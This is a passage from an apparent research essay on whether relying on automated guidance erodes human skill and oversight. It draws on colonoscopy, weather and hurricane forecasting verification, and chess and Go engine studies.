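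Practice without AI can also be worse for patients. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps of 5 mm or more in 39.5% of patients with the software and 31.9% without it. At those rates, they would miss such polyps in about eight more patients for every 100 colonoscopies they did without it. Experienced doctors found no more with the software, so their patients would lose little. The patients of trainees, who still have the most to learn, would therefore lose the most. Trainees could avoid this by practicing on recorded videos or by having an experienced colleague watch the screen.

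Even if unaided sessions don't preserve skill, a hospital needs them to find out whether its doctors are losing it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before it introduced the software and another 800 afterwards. Most hospitals would have to combine the results of many doctors to reach those numbers.

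## Weather forecasting: daily feedback and better guidance

Weather services can score their forecasts far faster than hospitals can score diagnoses, and they have kept records for decades while their computers improved. If regular feedback can protect people's judgment from the effects of accurate guidance, it should do so in weather forecasting.

### A forecaster's shift

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes the routine at a US government office that forecasts rain and temperature for the whole country. A rain forecaster studied observations of moisture, rising air and instability, compared several computer models, and drew lines on a map around the areas that would get a given amount of rain. For the first 6 to 12 hours, the forecaster relied most on observations. Beyond 36 hours, the forecast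 was almost always a blend of models, and the forecaster's job was to choose the blend. After the forecast went out, the center compared it with rain gauge and radar measurements, which meteorologists call verification.

The National Hurricane Center in Miami forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. It releases each forecast three hours after the observations it is based on. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that the newest run of the main American global model arrives about an hour too late to use, so forecasters use an earlier run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength. After the season, the center compares every forecast with a careful reconstruction of the storm's path.

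These forecasters oversee the guidance, since they can adopt or change it. They are better equipped than the radiologist who sees one suggested category because they can compare several models, and when the models disagree, at least one must be wrong.

### Calibration in the 1970s

The US National Weather Service began attaching a probability of rain to its public forecasts in 1965. A few years later, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler tested whether forecasters could also say how unsure they were about temperature (*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, 1973). Two experienced forecasters in Denver first named a temperature that the actual one was equally likely to be above or below. They then divided the range on each side into equally likely parts to get an interval with a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature, and a wider one with a 75% chance.

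Over 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside the 50% interval 45% of the time and inside the 75% interval 73% of the time. Most people do far worse. In experiments reviewed in *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside them. The review suggests that forecasters did better because they had used probabilities every day for years, though it doesn't rule out special instructions or something about temperature itself as the reason.

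A forecaster who says "30%" every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but tells the public nothing new. Weather services therefore use the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. The score for a single forecast is the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better.

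The table compares three forecasters over the same ten days, three of them wet.

| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| Says 60% on five days, including all three wet ones, and 0% on the others | Yes | 0.12 |
| Says 10% every day | No | 0.25 |

Murphy showed that the score has three parts. The first is the uncertainty in the weather itself, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in this example. The second is poor calibration, which adds 0.04 for the forecaster who always says 10%. The third is how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, which Murphy called resolution, and it subtracts 0.09 for the forecaster in the middle row. Forecasters can also expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. If they believe the chance of rain is 70%, they can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, but 0.30 if they say 100%.

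*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* describes samples of American forecasters' rain forecasts as relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution. The Denver forecasters showed a similar weakness. They knew how often they would be wrong, but their errors were only slightly larger on days when they gave wide intervals, so they had a limited sense of which days they would get wrong.

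Their skill with probabilities may also have been narrow. In Murphy and Winkler (1973), *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, 14 forecasters in St. Louis gave the chance of rain at each of five places in the area and the chance of rain anywhere in it. Rain at any one place is rain in the area, so the chance for the area must be at least as high as the chance for any place within it. In 59 of 770 cases, forecasters gave the area a lower chance than one of the places. In another 685, they gave it the same chance as the likeliest of the five places, which would be right only if rain anywhere in the area always meant rain at that place too. Forecasters gave the chance of rain at a point every working day, but did not normally give the chance for a whole area. Daily feedback seems to have taught them to forecast rain at a point, which they were scored on, but not much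 about the closely related task of forecasting it for an area.

### Snellman's "meteorological cancer"

By the 1970s, forecasters also had statistical guidance. Model Output Statistics, or MOS, converts the output of a physical model of the atmosphere into a local forecast, such as the probability of rain at a particular station. Leonard Snellman, who headed the scientific services division of the Weather Service's Western Region, wrote in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge. He called the slow spread of this habit "meteorological cancer."

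Snellman supported automation and wanted more and better guidance. But Snellman objected to a plan, popular with some managers, to have forecasters handle the first few hours and leave the rest to the computer until something critical happened. Snellman compared this to asking an athlete to perform under pressure without ever practicing. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators six years later.

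Incentives were also to blame, according to the paper. Supervisors usually criticized forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right. Some radiologists in the aneurysm experiment felt a similar pressure and said that, for legal reasons, they would follow up an AI finding they doubted.

Snellman's evidence for a decline was thin. The accuracy of forecasts for Chicago had declined slightly over six years, then risen for two. National forecasts of surface pressure had stopped improving after 1969, and Snellman suspected this was partly because the guidance had stopped improving and partly because forecasters were contributing less. Snellman acknowledged that such trends have other explanations.

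As a remedy, the Western Region's MAN/MOS program began in December 1975 to score the rain forecasts of nine offices and send them a weekly ranking. It ranked them by how far their Brier scores beat those of MOS, so that an office in rainy Seattle could compete fairly with one in dry Phoenix. Across 12,833 forecasts in the first winter, the forecasters' score of 0.098 was 12% better than the MOS score of 0.111. The margin was 19% for forecasts of the first 12 hours, 11% for the next 12 and 7% for the 12 after that.

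The forecasters' lead over MOS had narrowed in the winters before the program, and it widened again in the first winter of ranking. According to Snellman, they had never improved so much on guidance for the later periods. If the lead had narrowed because the forecasters' work got worse, the quick recovery suggests that they had been trying less hard rather than losing skill, since people don't usually relearn a lost skill in four months. But the program had no comparison group of unranked offices, and the set of stations changed from year to year. Better tools may also have helped. San Francisco, the top office, beat MOS by about 23%, which Snellman partly credited to its continuous loops of satellite pictures.

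The region also compared forecasts of cloud ceilings at 16 airports, where low cloud can stop planes from landing. The Weather Service's standard score rated forecasters and MOS about equally, and each picked the right category about 90% of the time. But the highest category, 2,000 feet and above, occurred in 90% of cases, so predicting it every time would have been right just as often. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of ceilings below 1,000 feet, while MOS predicted only 11%. Forecasters predicted these low ceilings two and a half times as often as MOS did, but their predictions were about as reliable, since the printed totals imply that about a third of the predictions from each were right. A manager who looked only at the standard score would have missed the forecasters' advantage.

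### The margin over guidance

The forecasters kept their lead in the following years. In *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1978 to March 1982*, Polger found that both temperature and rain forecasts kept improving, and that the average gap between the guidance and the local offices on temperature was about the same as in the previous four years.

Novak and colleagues plot about 30 years of forecasts of daily high temperatures. Over that longer period, forecasters' improvement on statistical guidance did shrink, though it recovered to about 5% in the last seven years. Part of the early drop occurred because the center began comparing its forecasters with modern MOS in 1998, instead of with an older, weaker system. Over the same 30 years, seven-day forecasts became as accurate as three-day forecasts had been in the late 1980s.

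Forecasters kept a large lead over individual models in predicting heavy rain. Novak and colleagues measured it with the threat score, which is the number of places where at least an inch of rain in a day was both forecast and observed, as a share of all the places where it was forecast, observed or both. For the day ahead, the forecasters' score was 20% to 40% higher than the two main American models' scores over two decades, and 5% to 15% higher than the European model's between 2008 and 2012. Their lead over the European model nearly doubled in those five years, so forecasters were apparently still learning to improve on good guidance.

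The result changed when the center compared its forecasters with the best automatic product instead of a single model. This product averaged many models, corrected some of their typical errors and added the effect of mountains. It was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline, and in 2012 its scores for heavy rain were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. A corrected average of many runs of the European model predicted temperatures five to seven days ahead more accurately than the forecasters did. Novak and colleagues asked whether human forecasters had lost their advantage in accuracy.

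Much of what forecasters used to add was routine correction, such as adjusting for a model that ran too warm in a certain valley. The center's software now did this by subtracting a running average of each model's past errors from its next forecast. The newest error had a weight of 2% in the average, so if the software updated once a day, it would take about 34 days to correct for half of a new, persistent error. A forecaster who noticed after a week that a model had started running warm could still beat the software for a while, but most of the time forecasters would have less to do.

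Forecasters kept an advantage over MOS when they made large changes to its temperature forecasts. Changes of a degree or so reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of 8°F or more were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. Forecasters seem to have had some ability to tell when the guidance was badly wrong, as an overseer must. But the result doesn't show how many large errors they left uncorrected, and MOS was not the best guidance available.

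### Better guidance or worse forecasters?

Forecasters' margin over the guidance would shrink if Snellman was right, but it would also shrink if forecasters were as good as ever and the guidance had improved. Suppose that, starting from the scores in the MAN/MOS program, the guidance improves from 0.111 to 0.090 and the forecasters improve from 0.098 to 0.085. The forecasters' margin falls from 12% to less than 6%, although their forecasts are 13% better than before.

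Better forecasts also would not prove that the forecasters had kept their judgment, because the official forecast contains the guidance and improves whenever the guidance does. A forecaster who only copied the new guidance would score 0.090, better than the forecasters of 1976. At the Weather Prediction Center, the yearly threat scores of forecasters and of the two American models rose and fell together, with correlations of about 0.9.

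One way to separate the explanations is to test whether forecasters still add information that the guidance lacks. Suppose a forecaster and the guidance have the same average squared error, and the correlation between their errors is r. Averaging the two forecasts multiplies the squared error by (1 + r)/2. If the forecaster copies the guidance, r is 1 and averaging gains nothing. If r is 0.8, the squared error falls by 10%. Forecasters who are no more accurate than the guidance could therefore still be contributing, and a weather service could check this in its archive. If the gain from averaging shrank over the years, forecasters would be adding less information of their own. But that could happen because the guidance had come to include what they knew, so this test can't show that their ability has declined.

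Researchers could get closer to an answer by taking every day on which the guidance was wrong by at least 8°F and counting how often the forecaster moved the predicted temperature substantially closer to the actual one. Better guidance makes such days rarer but does not necessarily change the share that forecasters correct. A falling share would be a warning sign that their judgment is weakening, although the errors that remain after guidance improves may be harder to spot.

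The most direct way to test whether forecasters' unaided skill has fallen would be to have them forecast comparable weather without guidance, repeatedly over the years. Murphy and Winkler ran an early experiment in two other offices on how guidance affects forecasters' rain probabilities, but weather services have little reason to withhold guidance from the people who warn the public. None of the verification records here contains a regular test of this kind, so they can't settle the question.

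Weather services have a measure of how hard the task was, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. In 2025, the Hurricane Center's errors in forecasting the wind speed of Atlantic storms were 16% to 50% larger than its average for the previous five years, but the storms were also harder to predict. The center also runs a simple statistical model that uses only the storm's recent behavior and past climate, and that model's errors grew by 19% to 90%. The official five-day forecasts had errors 46% smaller than the model's, compared with 32% smaller in the previous five years. Without such a baseline, a hospital that saw a similar rise in errors might suspect deskilling.

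### Hurricanes in 2025

The Hurricane Center first used AI-based models in its live forecasts during the 2025 season. Google DeepMind had developed one of them with the center. The table shows the average error in the storm's position, in nautical miles, for the official forecast and for the average of the DeepMind model's many runs.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
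|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. The difference was slight at 12 hours, but from 24 to 72 hours the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller. At those ranges, the official forecasts improved on their average for the previous five years by only 5% to 9%. In the eastern Pacific, where the forecasters set records for accuracy, the model was still 27% better at four days.

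These figures come from one season. The Atlantic comparison excludes the first two storms, leaving about a dozen, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share their errors. Still, the model did well in two oceans, and the official forecasts beat nearly everything else. Forecasters were cautious with the new model, which was reasonable before anyone knew how good it was, but copying it would have reduced their track errors at most ranges.

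People did better on the strength of storms. In the Atlantic, the official wind-speed errors were about the same as the model's, and in the eastern Pacific they were smaller at every range. From 2023 to 2025, forecasters also detected more episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, than the models available to them did. They had a higher threat score (or critical success index) too, so they didn't detect more episodes just by predicting rapid intensification all the time.

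That result provides little evidence about the newest AI, because the comparison covers three seasons and DeepMind's model was available for only part of the last one. Even so, it is a good example of what an overseer can add. Rapid intensification is rare and dangerous, and people who had seen the models' forecasts detected more of it than the models did. They may have used information that the models lacked or used poorly, such as fresh measurements from aircraft inside the storm.

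### Trusting a model that gives no reasons

A forecaster can't check DeepMind's forecast by following how the model produced it. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that a traditional model solves the equations of the atmosphere, while an AI model applies relationships learned from decades of past weather. Hogsett says researchers are working to help forecasters understand why an AI model produced its answer, and he expects a fuller explanation in a few years.

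In the meantime, the center has relied on track records. Hogsett says the AI models were tested before anyone used them for decisions, and that forecasters then spent a season gaining experience with them and began adding them to their other guidance. The aim was to learn how each model behaved in different situations and where it was weak. The center avoids judging a model by one storm. Hogsett says the AI models settled very early on the likely track and strength of Hurricane Melissa, but that traditional models did better in other cases.

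Forecasters can learn from a model's track record how much to trust it on average, but not whether tonight's forecast is one of the bad ones. To judge a single forecast, they can compare models. Hogsett points out that the AI and traditional models make different types of errors, so a disagreement between them is more informative than one between two similar models might be. A radiologist with one piece of software has no such second opinion unless the hospital provides one.

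This could matter most in record-breaking weather. An AI model's training data contains no examples of events more extreme than the records in it, so the model may predict something closer to those past events. Novak and colleagues noted a similar weakness in automatic corrections, which work well for recurring errors but less well in unusual weather because there are few past cases. The equations in a physical model still apply when the weather is unprecedented, although the model can be wrong for other reasons. A forecaster who saw the physical models predict a record and the AI models predict something milder would have a specific reason to doubt the AI.

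Forecasters can also be overconfident. Hogsett says that over many storms the official forecast is the most skillful, "surpassing any individual model," but the center's verification for 2025 contradicts this for most track forecasts. Such a claim would be hard to challenge in a field without published scores.

### Does fast scoring protect judgment?

Even with quick results, forecasters may need many cases to learn whether their changes to the guidance help. A forecaster whose changes improve it 55% of the time would need to make about 800 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from luck. One whose changes help 75% of the time would need only about 30. Forecasters can therefore learn fairly soon that their bold, well-founded changes work, but may make small changes for years without learning whether they do. An office can learn faster by pooling everyone's results, as the MAN/MOS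 program did.

Forecasters have fewer chances to learn from rare events, even when they see the results quickly. The Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid intensification in 2025, more than usual, and any one forecaster would have been on duty for only some of them.

Some errors also persist after scoring has exposed them. Several times a day, the Hurricane Center's forecasters estimate the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Their two-day probabilities are well calibrated. But from 2023 to 2025, cyclones formed more often than the seven-day probabilities implied, in both oceans and at most probability levels. The center extended these outlooks from five days to seven only in 2023, so forecasters may still be adjusting.

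Scoring probably increases forecasters' effort more than their knowledge. Snellman's rankings gave forecasters a reason to try to beat the guidance and made departing from it less risky, because a single bad departure mattered less than the season's total. The Weather Prediction Center later took a similar approach, having forecasters start from the best available guidance, encouraging them to change it only when they were confident, and showing them their results almost immediately. Novak and colleagues credit this approach with helping forecasters improve their lead over the European model. They also repeat meteorologist Lance Bosart's concern that forecasters may become less skilled at recognizing when to depart from guidance as automation increases.

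Public scores could reveal that loss only if they measured forecasters' departures from the guidance separately. A score for the official forecast reflects both the guidance and the forecaster's judgment. As hurricane forecasters give DeepMind's model more weight, their track forecasts will probably improve, whether or not they can still forecast a track without it.

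## Chess and Go: learning from an engine's answers

Chess and Go players study with engines, which are programs that analyze positions and choose moves, but they may not consult one during an ordinary tournament game. Tournament games therefore show how well players perform unaided, which weather services rarely find out about their forecasters.

Engines are also far stronger than the people who study with them. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) gives a rating of 3,641 for Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best player in history, peaked at 2,882. By the standard rating formula, Carlsen would score about 12 points in 1,000 games against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a point.

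### What an engine shows

For any position, an engine can display an evaluation, a best move and a line of play. The evaluation is an estimate of which player has the better position, often given as a probability of winning. The line is the sequence of moves the engine predicts for both sides.

An engine's evaluation and best move are verdicts, because they give the player nothing to check. A line of play is closer to a reason, because the player can follow it, try a different reply and see whether the engine has a good response. But a line doesn't show which of its moves matter or what idea connects them.

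*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a chess puzzle in which a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, chose to put the bishop on g5 first and retreat to e3 only after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square either way, but the detour leaves Black's pawn on h6. In one of AlphaZero's lines of play, White later sacrifices the queen. The sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 because Black's king is exposed, but without the pawn there, White is lost.

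After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained that the pawn on h6 would help White open an attack. A beginner who saw the same calculations might have learned only that the bishop goes to g5. Whether a line of play gives a player a usable reason for a move depends on how much the player already knows.

### Getting the answer before trying

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested what happens when learners can ask for the best move. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025) on how Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders*, they recruited 216 chess-club members who had trained for at least a year. The members practiced for 12 weeks against an engine matched to their level, alongside their usual coaching.

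*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, describes the two versions of the practice platform, which the researchers assigned at random. Both versions alerted students when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move. After the student moved, the platform either confirmed the choice or showed the missed move and explained it. One group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

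Students without the button improved by 64%, and those with it by 30%. The important difference was that students with the button could see the answer before trying to find it. The button also gave reasons, so the experiment did not compare answers without reasons to answers with them.

Students' requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, as Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The harm came from requests on problems that were difficult but within the student's reach. Help with trivial problems, or ones far beyond the student's ability, made little difference. Students with the button also did better during the practice games, at least at first, so a coach who watched only those games would have thought they were learning more.

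Students with the button played 24% fewer training games, which may explain part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%, accounting for 15 of the 34 points between the groups. The rest would have to come from learning less per game.

Students knew the button was bad for them. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on," Knowledge at Wharton reports. Asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of this group said they would have no tips at all, the most popular answer. Those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, but stronger players did not lose less than weaker ones. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers tested everyone again some weeks later.

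Neither group trained without AI. Both improved more than club members outside the study, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to that comparison, and those members had no access to the platform, the extra games or the cash rewards. The experiment therefore can't show whether the alerts helped, or whether students with the button learned less than they would have from the same games without any tips. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did include a group without AI, in an experiment on logic puzzles. That group's correct answers per minute rose by 1.95, compared with 1.32 for people with cheap AI help, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

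A radiologist who opens a mammogram with the AI's category already on the screen is in much the same position as a chess student who presses the button on every move. Radiologists' years of training may make relying on the AI less harmful to their judgment, but skill did not protect people in the chess experiment from relying on the button, and young radiologists are still learning.

### Feedback on wins and losses

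Many players use an engine only after the game, when they have already made their own decisions. This avoids the problem with the button, but it is hard to show that it helps.

Riedl and Bogert collected 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against computer opponents on Lichess, a free chess website. After a game, players can ask Stockfish to rate every move and show better ones. Lichess shows whether someone requested this analysis but not who did, so the researchers used games with only one human player.

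Players were about twice as likely to request analysis after a win (21%) as after a loss (11%). In a simple regression, each analyzed loss was associated with a 0.05-point rise in the accuracy of a player's later moves, and each analyzed win with a 0.05-point fall. At that rate, 20 analyzed losses would correspond to a one-point rise on a scale of 0 to 100, where the standard deviation across games is 6.5 points.

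Studying losses may help more than studying wins because a lost game contains mistakes to correct, while analysis of a win may mostly make the player feel good. The pattern could also arise because players choose which games to analyze. Someone who is working hard at chess may study more losses and also improve for other reasons, such as reading or solving puzzles.

In a later version of the paper, the researchers tried to correct for this self-selection, and both effects fell to zero. They conclude that motivated players would have learned as much without the engine's feedback. The abstract still describes feedback on wins as harmful and feedback on losses as helpful, which the corrected analysis does not support.

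The correction relies partly on whether a player had ever used the analysis before, and it treats first use as the point when the player discovered the feature. But players may also start using it because they have become more serious about chess, which is the kind of motivation the correction is supposed to remove. The data therefore don't settle whether feedback after the game makes people better players.

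### AlphaGo's moves and the analysis behind moves

Go provides the closest thing to a natural experiment on the separate effects of answers and reasons, because professionals saw superhuman moves before they had any analysis of them. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals could study its moves, and in May 2017 DeepMind published 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself. But they couldn't ask the program about other positions, and they argued about why it had chosen its stranger moves.

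In October 2017, developers released Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, and study tools soon followed. For any position, a tool such as Lizzie displayed several promising moves, the probability of winning after each, and how play might continue. Players could also enter their own moves and see how the program would respond.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. They used Leela Zero to estimate a player's chance of winning, V, after the move the player made and after the move the program would have made instead. Their measure of quality is the difference:

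gap = V(program's move) − V(player's move)

If the chance of winning is 55% after the program's move and 51.5% after the player's, the gap is 3.5 percentage points, which is about the average in the data. A gap of zero means the player chose the same move as the program.

Over the first 50 moves of a game, the average gap barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, then narrowed once the open programs were available. To test whether the programs were responsible, the researchers compared other players with professionals who were doing military service when the programs appeared and went without them for at least six months. Relative to this group, the other players improved by 0.28 points per move after October 2017 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.46). When only AlphaGo's moves were available, they improved by 0.08 points, which could be chance. Military service before AlphaGo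 had no significant effect on the gap, so service by itself probably doesn't explain the result.

In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an AI during an online match. The player's average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in all others. Copying the program narrowed the gap by 1.33 points, nearly five times as much as professionals in general gained from studying with such programs.

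Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning but not from its actions alone. The evidence that players did not learn from the actions alone is weak. The confidence interval for the AlphaGo period runs from a worsening of 0.18 points to an improvement of 0.34, which includes the 0.28 points players gained later. AlphaGo's moves may have helped by a similar amount without the study detecting it.

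Besides making reasons available, the open programs gave professionals many more answers. Before, professionals had only a limited number of AlphaGo's games to study. Afterwards they could get an answer for any position, including every position from their own latest defeat. A player might have improved by using the tool only to find out which moves were bad, without understanding why. Players may also have needed time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, as the 50 games it played against itself appeared only five months before Leela Zero.

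Almost all the improvement came in the first 50 moves, and the researchers saw none between moves 51 and 140. Similar positions come up often early in a game, so a player can memorize good answers to them, but later positions rarely repeat and require general principles. If professionals had absorbed the program's reasoning, they should have shown some improvement in the later moves too, although the middle of a Go game is so complicated that the principles may be harder to learn.

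*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in 749,190 moves by professionals. After the public release of an AI program, their play improved, especially early in the game, and matched the program's suggestions more closely. This, too, could reflect either memory or understanding.

A more direct test would have given some professionals a tool that showed only the best move and others a tool that showed the full analysis, with equal time to practice. Without such a test, the Go results show that professionals learned from programs they could query, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from reasons.

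### Practice against a machine that explains nothing

Evidence from early chess computers makes the practice explanation more plausible. The first commercial machines went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players had almost no access to them until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference in access to study more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

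These machines served mainly as opponents. The player made a move, the machine replied, and the player had to work out what was good about the reply. Even so, access to them raised players' ratings by about 11 points, enough to score about 16 more points in 1,000 games against a previously equal opponent. The estimate covers everyone in a region where the machines were on sale, whether or not they used one, so the benefit to users was probably larger.

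The timing supports the researchers' explanation, although Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many ways. Western players gained an advantage after 1977 and lost it after 1989, when Soviet players could buy chess computers too. Gaessler and Piezunka also found that the benefit went mostly to players weaker than the best machine available at the time, and that it was larger in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were harder to find.

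People can learn from a machine that gives no reasons, as long as they have to make their own moves against it. The chess students who pressed the button got an explanation with every answer, but learned less than those who had to look for the move themselves. Both results suggest that what learners have to do for themselves matters a great deal, though neither means that reasons are useless.

The machines seem to have been poor practice for one skill, taking advantage of an opponent's blunders. Players with access to them were worse at it. The researchers' explanation is that people blunder because they are tired or distracted, and machines don't get tired or distracted, so players who practiced against machines saw fewer such mistakes. The first machines played no better than amateurs, so they must have made plenty of mistakes, but perhaps not the kind that people make.

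Of the tasks in these studies, spotting an opponent's blunder is the closest to an overseer's. The result resembles one from the visual search experiments, where students who practiced finding a planted letter got no better at finding other letters. People seem to learn to catch the kinds of errors they encounter. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a training program might work better if it occasionally blundered as a person would, because players would then stay alert for mistakes.

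### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess computers taught ordinary tournament players things that stronger humans already knew. Schut and colleagues asked whether an AI could teach the best players something new. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity associated with its plans. They kept the patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each pattern.

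Four grandmasters first solved puzzles for three or four of these patterns. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and lines of play, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same patterns. The table converts their published percentages into numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles | Gain in percentage points |
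|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. The smallest gain amounts to a single puzzle.

The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so the researchers could not tell whether the lines caused the improvement. The second set may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty could vary. The grandmasters may also have noticed that the answers tended to be surprising and started looking for unnatural moves. That would have raised their scores, because a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

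The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one pattern before seeing AlphaZero's lines. Afterwards, the same player solved two of four and could explain the point of AlphaZero's moves. In other cases, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. The researchers suspect that these players fell back on familiar strategies. They had seen the right answer but did not trust it, and they got the same score as if they had never thought of the move.

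### Can a strong player still correct an engine?

A player can learn a lot from an engine without being able to tell when it is wrong. Freestyle and correspondence chess test the ability to spot an engine's errors more directly, because players can use engines during the game and so act as their overseers. In freestyle chess, a person works with one or more engines and decides on each move. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines.

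*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2022) compares chess performance in human, engine and combined play. People's success when playing with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how well they played alone. The researchers attribute this success to a separate ability that arises when people and engines work together.

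This seems to conflict with the earlier formula, in which a more accurate person catches more of the AI's errors. But a stronger engine makes fewer errors to catch, so a grandmaster's extra knowledge may rarely change a move. Other skills may matter more, such as knowing which positions to search for longer or what to do when two engines disagree. Differences in who enters these events could also be enough to make chess ability look unhelpful. A weak player has little reason to compete unless they are unusually good with engines, while a grandmaster may enter without that skill.

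If the finding holds in medicine, the radiologist who reads scans best alone may not be the best person to oversee the software. But the journal received the paper in January 2020, and engines have become stronger since, so the paper is weak evidence that people could still improve on an engine's moves in 2026.

Correspondence chess results are hard to interpret because most top-level games end in draws. Draws would be common whether the players simply copied their engines or both caught whatever errors their engines made. A better test would pit a person with an engine against the same engine alone, with equal computing power and time. Even then, if the person added only 10 rating points and nine games in ten were draws, researchers would need about 950 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the contribution.

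Players can also fail by rejecting good advice. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament players to evaluate positions, then let them revise their answers after advice from a stronger or weaker player. Good advice didn't help weaker players catch up, partly because they lost more than stronger players did by sticking to their first evaluation. The advice came from people, so players might respond differently to an engine's.

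Studying with engines may also make people less independent of them. Riedl and Bogert found that players who had requested more analysis were more likely to repeat their recent openings. They also found that the variety of openings on Lichess fell slightly after updates whose release notes contained the word "analysis" and rose after other updates, though the word is only a rough guide to what changed. Still, a player who learns an opening from Stockfish will tend to share any mistake that Stockfish makes in it. An overseer who learned this way would perform better overall but catch fewer of the engine's remaining errors.

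### When the engine marks the answers

Engines are so rarely wrong that most of these studies measure learning rather than error-catching. Researchers who treat an engine's answers as the truth also can't find out whether people are able to correct it. In the Go study, Shin and colleagues used Leela Zero to judge every professional, so if a player found a better move than the program's, their measure would usually have recorded a mistake. In the AlphaZero study, any move that differed from AlphaZero's counted as wrong.

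Chess could be an unusually good way to test oversight, because researchers can weaken an engine on purpose. They could ask players to approve or override the moves of an engine that searches only briefly, then score those decisions with a full-strength engine. They could make the weak engine wrong on one move in three for some players and one in 300 for others. Half of each group would see only the engine's chosen move, and the other half would also see the sequence of moves it calculated would follow. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of rare errors from the effect of missing reasons.

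The players would have to be good enough to recognize some of the weakened engine's errors. Those errors might also be easier to spot than a strong engine's, because a brief search can miss tactics that an experienced player sees at once. Researchers could reduce this problem by using only positions where it takes a long search to reveal the weakened engine's mistake, but some players would then have no realistic chance of catching it.

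## Whether giving reasons helps people catch errors

Many studies, in medicine and in laboratory tasks, have compared people who see only an AI's verdict with people who see the same verdict with reasons. If the lack of reasons is the main thing weakening oversight, people who get reasons should reject more of the AI's wrong verdicts.

### What counts as a reason

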